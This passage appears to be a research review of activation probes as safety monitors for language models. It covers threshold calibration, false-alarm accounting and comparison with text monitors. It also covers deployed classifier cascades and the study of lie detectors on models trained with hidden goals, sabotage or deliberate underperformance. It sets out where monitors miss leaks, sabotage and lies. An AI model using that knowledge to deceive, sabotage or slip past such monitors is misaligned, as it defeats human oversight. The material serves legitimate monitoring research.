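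At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, probe A detects just over 90 per cent of harmful conversations and probe B detects none. Probe B is useful only if the operator can accept false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless traffic. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of harmful and harmless cases, including the many pairs in which the harmless case scores far below any threshold an operator would choose.

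Gao found that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions. A probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request had an AUROC of 0.934 and detected 77.8 per cent of refusals at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 per cent. After Gao retrained it to focus on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell to 0.918, but detection rose to 81.1 per cent and actual false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent. This result was only exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version retrained for a 5 per cent limit detected fewer refusals than the original probe.

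### Specifying the alarm

Gao lists eight things a developer has to settle before a probe's results can support a claim about an alarm, and calls the list an operational validity contract. This report adds its own examples.

- **Target:** the event that the alarm should flag. "The user asks for help with an attack" and "the model provides it" are different targets.
- **Observability:** the information that a monitor without access to activations could use at the same moment, such as the conversation so far.
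- **Identity:** what counts as the same case, so that rewordings of one request do not appear in both the training set and the test set.
- **Timing:** when the monitor reads the score, relative to the event.
- **Unit:** the message, conversation or task on which an alarm uses up review time.
- **Comparator:** the text monitor that the probe has to beat, including the data and computing power it may use.
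- **Calibration:** the separate cases and the rule that determine the threshold.
- **Cost:** delay, memory, review work and the losses from stopping something harmless.

What it means to call an alarm reliable depends partly on its timing. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) provides an example. The experiment put two AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, in a shared workspace. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had ordered it never to share. The other asked for the secret over up to 20 rounds. Before each call to the first agent's model, a linear probe read the activations at the last token of the input.

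In development tests on the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe picked out the call that leaked the secret with an AUROC of 0.96. When Raghav refitted it to predict leaks in advance, the AUROC was 0.75 for whether the next call would leak and 0.53, close to chance, for whether the agent would ever leak. A reliable alarm also needs a carefully defined target. Just after the agent had read the secret, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure, including those the operator permitted, so it is better described as an alarm for disclosures than for broken rules.

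Gao also distinguishes three levels of claim:

1. Representation accessibility requires a probe that ranks held-out cases well. Despite the name, this is decodability and not a representation claim.
2. Restricted predictive value also requires the probe to improve on a capable text monitor that has the same information at the same moment.
3. Alarm-policy validity also requires a threshold fixed on separate cases, acceptable error rates at that threshold, enough positive cases in the test, evidence that the calibration cases resemble the deployment, and a statement of costs.

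The third level comes closest to a monitoring claim, but requiring a probe to pass the second level first is stricter than monitoring needs. A probe that matches a text monitor with a ten-thousandth of the compute fails the second level and so can't reach the third, even though its alarms might be reliable enough to act on. Gao acknowledges that such a probe can still be useful as a first filter because it takes so little compute.

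### Repeated chances for a false alarm

A long conversation or task gives a monitor many opportunities to raise a false alarm. If each opportunity has a false-alarm probability p, and the opportunities are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5 per cent and independent alarms, the probability of at least one alarm is 23 per cent over five opportunities, 40 per cent over ten and 64 per cent over twenty. If the alarms are not independent, Gao shows only that this probability lies between p and np, capped at 1, where n is the number of opportunities. It equals p if the alarms always occur together, and np if they never do. The error rate for single messages therefore does not determine the error rate for a conversation, however many messages are tested, so the developer has to count alarms per conversation.

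Raghav did this for the agent probe. The threshold allowed alarms on 5 per cent of calls in control episodes, in which the other agent never asked for the secret. In new test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82 per cent. Of the calls it flagged, 24 per cent were real leaks. About 2 per cent of the calls in this test were leaks. If one call in 10,000 were a leak, only about one alarm in 670 would be real at the same error rates.

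Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, about 69 per cent of such episodes would contain at least one. The actual figure was 59 per cent, because alarms tended to fall in the same episodes. This may be acceptable if each alarm sends one call to a reviewer, but if an alarm stops the agent, most well-behaved agents would be stopped. Raghav also tried a threshold strict enough to stop only about one well-behaved agent in twenty. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes, or 26 per cent.

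### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer usually sets a threshold by scoring cases known to be harmless and picking a value that few of them exceed. With only a handful of cases, the threshold depends heavily on chance. Gao uses a standard statistical result to calculate how many cases a developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of harmless cases will set off the alarm.

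Take the strictest rule, which puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. This threshold is too low if more than 5 per cent of harmless units in the real traffic would exceed it. That can only happen if all m calibration cases came from the lower-scoring 95 per cent of harmless units, and the probability of this is at most 0.95^m. The developer needs

0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

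and therefore at least 59 cases. For a limit of 10 per cent the minimum is 29, for 1 per cent it is 299, and for 0.01 per cent it is almost 30,000. A larger sample allows a less strict rule. With 100 harmless cases, for example, the developer can use the second-highest score for a 5 per cent limit and the fifth-highest for a 10 per cent limit.

The calculation assumes that the cases come from the same population as the later traffic and are independent, so ten versions of one prompt do not count as ten cases. The cases must also not have been used in training, since a probe fits its training cases better than new ones. When Raghav set the strict threshold on training episodes, it stopped 29 per cent of well-behaved agents in the test instead of the intended 5 per cent. A properly certified threshold limits only false alarms, and the alarm may still detect very little.

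### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied these requirements in four settings:

- **High stakes:** the monitor detects high-stakes conversations in the data of McKenzie and colleagues.
- **Refusal:** the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, will refuse a request before it has written anything.
- **Prompt injection:** an agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B reads text in which an attacker has placed instructions, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents.
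- **Browser tasks:** before each action in a program for managing customer records, the monitor predicts whether an agent's task will fail. The tasks come from another test environment, ST-WebAgentBench.

Gao fixed the procedure before running the test on prompt injection and browser tasks, but analysed the high-stakes and refusal data retrospectively, after seeing earlier results on them. In each setting, Gao compares a text monitor, an activation monitor and a combination of the two. The text monitor uses only words in the high-stakes setting, but also uses forecasts from a larger language model in the others. The table gives the detection rate followed by the actual false-alarm rate at thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5 and 10 per cent.

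| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% limit: detected / false alarms | 10% limit: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% / 0.3% | 66.6% / 5.0% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% / 1.0% | 64.6% / 2.0% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% / 4.7% | 74.1% / 11.8% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% / 1.8% | 77.8% / 8.7% |
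| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| Prompt injection | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% / 2.7% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% / 0% | 52.6% / 18.7% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |
| | Both | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations clearly helped in the high-stakes and refusal settings. Adding them to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes conversations by 26 percentage points at the 5 per cent limit (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 43). The gain at the 10 per cent limit was 8 points, which could be due to chance. For refusals, the gains were 11 points at the 5 per cent limit and 4 at the 10 per cent limit. When Gao left out the 207 of 969 refusal test requests that also appeared in the training data, the gain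 at the 5 per cent limit was still 8 points.

In the prompt-injection test, the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one, so the same case could count as both. There were 75 cases with a safe attempt and 38 with an unsafe one, two fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. At the 5 per cent limit, the activation monitor detected two of the 38. At the 10 per cent limit, it detected 20 but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent. The threshold was based on enough calibration cases, but it did not suit the test cases.

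Another monitor in this test, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5 per cent limit. This contrast is somewhat misleading because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate is for sets of ten, and Gao warns against treating the two as measurements of the same thing. The monitor that used the last token allows a fairer comparison, since it had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases and detected two unsafe ones. The low detection rates also depend partly on the use of ten attempts. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the same limit, and the combined monitor detected 2.

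For browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few even for a 10 per cent limit. The procedure then sets no threshold, so the alarm can never go off. This produces zero false alarms, which Gao rightly does not count as a success.

The high-stakes and refusal monitors reached Gao's second level, and the other two reached only the first. None reached the third, which required 80 per cent detection at both limits. Gao chose that figure, and the refusal monitor came close to it at the 10 per cent limit, so an operator with modest needs might accept a policy that fails the audit. The four settings are not a random sample, so they do not show how often activation monitors fail. Gao did not measure the work of reviewing alarms or the losses from blocking harmless tasks. The audit shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still detect too few cases at a low false-alarm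 rate, have too few cases to set a threshold, or have a threshold that does not suit new cases.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A model computes its activations from its input, so anyone who has the model and the whole input can calculate them. Activations therefore cannot contain more information about a future event than the input does. Gao points out that a text monitor with unlimited ability could do at least as well as any probe. In practice, text monitors have limited data and computing power, and a probe can use computation the model has already done. To find out how much the probe adds, a developer must compare it with a good text monitor on the same cases, at the same moment and at the same false-alarm rate.

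The result of comparing a probe with a text monitor can depend on which monitor is used. Raghav first compared the agent probe with a commercial monitor that had received no training on the task. At similar flag rates, the monitor caught 26 per cent of leaking calls and the probe caught 82 per cent. Raghav then trained a simple word-frequency classifier on the same labelled calls as the probe. Its AUROC on the test episodes was 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe. Most of the probe's apparent advantage came from training on labels. The classifier still caught fewer leaks than the probe at the same flag rate, which matters for an alarm, so the activations may have added useful information.

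A monitor can also use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its most likely next token. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to identify where language models predict text badly, then controlled for confidence and the overall size of the activations. With these controls, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's prediction error fell from 0.51 to 0.29 in GPT-2, and by an average of 60 per cent across 14 models.

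In some models, Carmichael's probe provided useful information beyond the model's confidence. On question-answering tasks, it flagged 20 per cent of answers and caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence alone had missed. In other models, even ones from the same family, it added hardly any information. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe's added value on one model will carry over to another.

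### Whether the score is repeatable

A probe can give the same conversation a different score on different hardware, or on the same hardware when it is busier. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the number format and the batch size, which is how many inputs the hardware processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise positive film reviews and spam messages, and tested them with three batch sizes and three number formats.

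For probes that read the end of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of verdicts changed between two configurations, or about 760 in a million conversations. No verdict changed in 201,960 comparisons that used the most precise of the three formats and varied only the batch size. For probes that read the twentieth token the model wrote, 2.8 per cent of verdicts changed. Most of these changes occurred because rounding had changed the outcome of a close choice between two possible tokens, and the model had gone on to write different text. Where the text differed, 12.9 per cent of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15 per cent where it was the same.

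These changes barely affected accuracy. At the twentieth token it moved by 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, and AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case. To reproduce an alarm, a reviewer should score the text the model originally wrote rather than have the model generate it again. The two tasks were fairly easy and the batches were small. Khatri expects more verdicts to change with safety probes, because their cases are harder and their false-alarm rates have to be low.

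### New inputs and updated models

Real inputs often differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks in long prompts. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. The team selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts. Training directly on long prompts gave a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much.

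A few examples from the deployment can also help. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the kind of data they wanted to monitor.

Updates to the monitored model can also make an unchanged probe fail. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tests linear probes on two open models before and after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2 per cent of the combinations tested. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, did so in 43 to 54 per cent, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

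Detection at a low false-alarm rate fell more than AUROC did. The study's high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points. Probes for private information were the most fragile, losing 0.05 or more of AUROC in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe.

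The information was usually still present in the updated model, and probes retrained on the new activations recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. The study also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe can be used on them. This repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. But a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70, which is too low a standard for most alarms. After a repair, an operator still has to measure the error rates at the threshold in use.

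### Probes in production and close to it

McKenzie and colleagues built their high-stakes probes as a research system, but with deployment in mind. They estimate that a probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a large language model used as a monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best such model detected 55 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best probe detected 43 per cent. They conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users, and propose using the probe as a first filter.

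In their version, a language model checks the conversations whose probe scores lie closest to the middle of the ranking. This works for a test set that is half high-stakes, because the doubtful cases are in the middle. In traffic where high-stakes conversations are rare, the middle of the ranking would consist of ordinary conversations, so an operator would need a different way to choose which ones to check.

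Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyber misuse of Gemini. Because attacks are very rare, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity counted for much less. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team prompted to classify the same requests.

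| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Short everyday coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long everyday coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about cybersecurity | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

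The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, but with a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent, it would raise 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. These figures all come from test sets, and the team does not report error rates on live traffic.

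Anthropic has published some figures from live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system from the company's post on its next generation of classifiers. The system monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the score of a classifier built from a smaller model.

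The system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without affecting the answers. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier. In a million exchanges, the classifier would receive about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused 90 per cent of those, 90 of the 500 refusals would be correct, compared with 90 of the 10,089 exchanges flagged by the single alarm above. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they only use computing time.

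Cunningham and colleagues also compared this system with an earlier cascade that used two text classifiers and no probe. The new system needed about an eighth of the computing power but refused slightly more live traffic, 0.050 per cent against 0.036. Testers found one serious weakness in the new system and five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade, but these numbers are too small to show which system is harder to defeat. The clearest benefit of the probe is therefore that it saves computing power.

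There is also some evidence that the probe adds information. On past attempts to defeat the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Raghav, by contrast, found no benefit from a second check on the same text. That system stopped the agent only when both monitors flagged a call, and the text monitor missed most leaks at the strict threshold used. Averaging the two scores, as Anthropic does, lets a high score from one monitor make up for a moderate score from the other.

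The refusal rate on live traffic shows that at most 0.05 per cent of exchanges were false alarms, meaning harmless exchanges that the system would have refused. It does not show what share of harmful exchanges the system would have caught, because that would require finding the ones it missed. To estimate that share, Cunningham and colleagues rely on testers, whose harmful requests are known but may not resemble those of real users. People can check the labels on these exchanges by reading the answers and judging whether they would help someone build a weapon, but they have no such direct way to check labels for a probe meant to detect the model's own intentions or beliefs.

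## When the event to be flagged is itself an internal state

Criterion validity depends on labels that people can establish without using the probe's score. If a probe flags a request for malware, a reviewer can read the request and decide whether the flag was right without knowing the model's internal state. Lies are harder to label. Suppose a model says that a bridge opened in 1987, when it really opened in 1978. The statement is a lie if the model believed it to be false and a mistake otherwise, but the reviewer can't tell which by reading the statement.

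To calculate the error rates of a probe used as an alarm for lies, someone has to sort the test cases into lies and mistakes, which requires evidence about what the model believed. A monitoring claim about lies therefore depends on some of the evidence that a representation claim would need, even though the operator doesn't have to show that the probe reads the model's beliefs. This criterion problem affects text monitors as much as probes.

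| Event to flag | What a labeller has to know |
|---|---|
| A user asks for malware | The text of the request |
| An agent pays someone the user did not name | The user's instructions and the payment |
| A model says something false | The facts |
| A model says something it believes to be false | The model's belief |
| A model tries to mislead someone in order to achieve a goal | The model's beliefs and its goal |

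### Why examples of deception are hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the last row of the table, which they call strategic deception and define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

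Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex rather than a plan. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also describe a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learnt to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide its bias or only acquired a habit of wording. To tell these apart, researchers have to change what the audience seems to believe and see whether the model adapts. Reflexes and plans may have little in common internally, so a perfect detector of strategic deception could do badly on a test set that mixes them.

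Role-play is a second difficulty. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene describing the agent's posture and steady voice, in which the agent assures the President that the documents are safe. MASK would count this as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines is not trying to deceive the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, most rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. The researchers acknowledge that asking the question may have made the models notice that the prompts were artificial.

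Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one context and assume that it persists in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt, the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation, that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was hard to talk out of this identity, whereas after the MASK prompts, a request to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it was not just obeying instructions. If the system prompt did change Gemini's belief, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

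All three difficulties depend on what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the model's behaviour. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a conversation its only actions are the statements in question. On this view a model could also have a belief without any readable pattern in its activations, so a probe might fail to learn to detect the belief even from perfect labels.

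A researcher can settle by definition whether a model lies when it says something false in role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It samples five answers to each question, discards questions the assistant gets wrong, and labels any later contradiction as a lie, including one in role-play. Other researchers can reproduce these labels, but a probe that predicts them detects departures from the assistant's usual answer. Whether such a departure in role-play is a lie still depends on the definition.

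### Five ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds. They consider all of them useful and none sufficient.

- Researchers could detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the labels still depend on belief. Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause the same trouble as before.
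- They could take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An explicit plan to deceive usually settles the matter. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector that only recognises written plans would look perfect.
- They could fine-tune a model to hold a known belief. The training may produce only a habit, and they have to check for the belief in the same ways as in any other model.
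- They could study behaviour outside constructed tests, especially in agents, whose actions may contradict their words. Such behaviour often has many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple deception also works on strategic deception. It may do so, but nobody can show this without examples of strategic deception.

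These objections are convincing against the claim that a detector finds strategic deception. They matter less to an operator who can name an observable event to flag. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that specifying what a detector should catch in current models may be much easier.

### A dataset of knowing falsehoods

The first workaround is the main reply to the criterion problem, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, have developed it furthest. Their target is the knowing falsehood, a response with at least one statement that the model believes to be false. Intent is irrelevant, and so are true statements that mislead. They count a model as believing something if any of three criteria holds:

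1. The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a tool the model has used.
2. The model says it when the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to say the opposite, and change as little else as possible.
3. The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without internalising it.

A falsehood that meets the first criterion is contextual, and a labeller can recognise it from the transcript alone. Any other falsehood is introspective, and recognising it requires some knowledge of the particular model. The criteria are clear enough for others to apply, but meeting one doesn't guarantee that the model believes its statement is false. The model may overlook a tool result, pressure may change its belief rather than make it lie, and training may produce a habit rather than a belief.

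The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, all labelled from context or well-known facts. About three quarters of them add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The label applies to the reply:

| First answer | Reply | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Falsehood |
| False | Yes | Falsehood |
| False | No | Honest |

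Because the data contain all four combinations, a probe cannot succeed by recognising only a false first answer or only the word "yes". Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong. They base this estimate on comparing the labels with those of Claude Fable 5, so it measures agreement about the transcripts and does not show what any model believes.

The team trained four kinds of probe, all on activations from the same six layers. The last column gives the number of trainable values for the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

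| Probe | Tokens read | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | The last token of the reply | One linear probe per layer, averaged | 25,000 |
| MLP ensemble | The last token of the reply | One small neural network per layer, averaged | 6.3 million |
| EFC | The whole final question and reply | A linear score from the average activation and from how activations vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
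| Axial | The whole final question and reply | A small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers | 7.3 million |

To score a conversation, the researchers usually append a question and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They subtract the probe's score for the truthful reply from its score for the lie. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

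### Sabotage, which people can label from outside

Hollinsworth and colleagues first tested the probes on agents in two environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some episodes its system prompt also included a hidden one, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger. Another language model labelled each step according to whether the action served the hidden task. After each step in SHADE-Arena, the probe read the agent's reply to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"

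The strongest probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe's detection rate for steps from the start of the sabotage onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor built from Kimi K3, a large open model. The probe architectures performed similarly on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena the axial and EFC probes reached 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

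These results support a monitoring claim about sabotage. They avoid the criterion problem because the labels describe actions, so the probes' error rates here do not depend on what any agent believed, even though the probes were trained on falsehoods.

The comparison with text monitors has some weaknesses. The team set each threshold on the test steps themselves, so the false-positive rate could be higher on new traffic. The text monitors also did not see the system prompt, whereas the probe's activations came from an agent whose context included the order to carry out the hidden task. The probe could not succeed just by detecting that order, because the harmless cases included earlier steps from the same episodes, when the order was also in context. But the probe's advantage might be smaller for an agent that decided on sabotage by itself, without such an order.

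### The same denial, true and false

For introspective falsehoods, the team needed cases in which the visible text does not determine the label. In one test, they kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model followed the hint but said it would have given the same answer without the hint, the reply counted as a lie under the second criterion. The axial probe and a much simpler measure, the model's self-report, were both nearly perfect on most of the larger models. The self-report compares the probabilities that the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie.

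Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. A judge model rated the answers, and the team discarded the 81 to 92 per cent that it did not rate as clearly false or clearly truthful. The ratings also don't show that the models knew the truth, which remains an assumption about their training.

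The best evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault. Two of them deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it and is lying. With the models' reasoning removed from the transcripts, the axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which a monitor that reads only the denial could not do.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a model whose denial that it promotes a company is true or false depending on one line of its system prompt. If the line describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers its answers about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. If the line describes a free customer, the model behaves normally. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 test conversations with enterprise customers and in none of 159 with free customers.

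With enterprise customers, the probe separated the false denials from the model's true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. With free customers, denials of the Bird Labs goal were true, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of them, so the question's topic can't explain most of the result. But the AUROC with free customers was still 0.745, and it would have been about 0.5 if the score depended only on lying. Either something else about these questions raises the score, or a trace of the goal remains. The probe may also detect that the model is pursuing a concealed goal rather than that it believes its reply is false. An operator could use either signal as an alarm.

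The results varied more across all eight models with hidden goals. The table compares the axial probe with self-report and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The third column gives the share of lies the probe caught at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught | Oracle AUROC | Self-report AUROC |
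|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Assumes that the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Assumes that the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
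| Underperforms in maths | 0.63 | 5% | 0.80 | 0.72 |

### Why an earlier study found probes ineffective

Seven of these eight models come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Cooney and colleagues tested four methods: an earlier probe called Apollo, their own Did-You-Lie probe, a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and a language model that judged the chain of thought. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's answer when someone asks whether it has just lied.

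They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates and is 0.5 at chance. When a prompt told models to lie, the medians for the probes and the classifier were between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models trained to hide something, Apollo fell to 0.52, the classifier to 0.50 and Did-You-Lie to 0.65. The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82.

The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. The FIBS probe caught a median of 40 per cent of lies at a 2 per cent false-positive rate, a balanced accuracy of only about 0.69. That is not far above the 0.65 for Did-You-Lie, even though the FIBS thresholds came from each model's own honest answers,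 which makes the task easier.

The FIBS probe does rank cases better. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared AUROCs on the seven shared models and found a median of 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Their own single-layer linear probes reached between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so reading several layers and many tokens accounts for about half of the gap when compared with the best layer and all of it when compared with the worst. They did not separate the effects of other differences, such as the training data and the questions. In this comparison the axial probe also read denials with the chain of thought still in the context. With the reasoning removed, and a somewhat different set of honest answers, its median on the same models was 0.90.

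Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors help auditors even if they detect only something correlated with lying, and the strong hope is that they support confident claims about what a model believes. The FIBS results strengthen the case for the weak hope but do not fulfil the strong one, since at a low false-positive rate the probe missed most of the lies told by six of the eight models.

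### How weak labels change reported accuracy

Cooney and colleagues took unusual care to show that their models held the beliefs they denied. They kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the belief, and tested whether it affected the models' behaviour on new tasks. For example, a model that secretly assumes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. Of their two base models, the newer one produced models that acted on the assumed gender in 78 per cent of such cases.

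They point out that this procedure is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so a test set can contain only lies that some method can detect. Their selection also favoured the judge that reads the chain of thought, because it excluded the lies that would have been hardest for that judge to detect.

Research on human lies has faced the same problem for longer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models that classify people's statements as true or deceptive, and found a pooled accuracy of 74.4 per cent. Only about one report in eight used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. Reported accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers had told people to lie or tell the truth but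 could not verify each statement, and 5.2 points lower when they had inferred the labels from indirect evidence such as court decisions. These are associations between studies, so other differences may contribute.

A simple calculation shows how accuracy can move in both directions. If a detector is right with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong independently of the detector's errors, then

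measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a detector is right 90 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 82 per cent when the two sets of errors are independent. But if the detector is wrong in exactly the same cases as the labels, its measured accuracy is 100 per cent. Telling a model to lie is much like assigning a person to the lying group in an experiment, and a probe may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie.

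### When the probe and the label disagree

The probe did worst on the model that underperforms in maths, and Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that this model may not believe it has the goal of underperforming in the transcripts the probe reads. If so, its denials would not be lies, and the probe would be right not to flag them. As Cronbach and Meehl said of any failed prediction, the fault could lie in the measure, the theory or the experiment.

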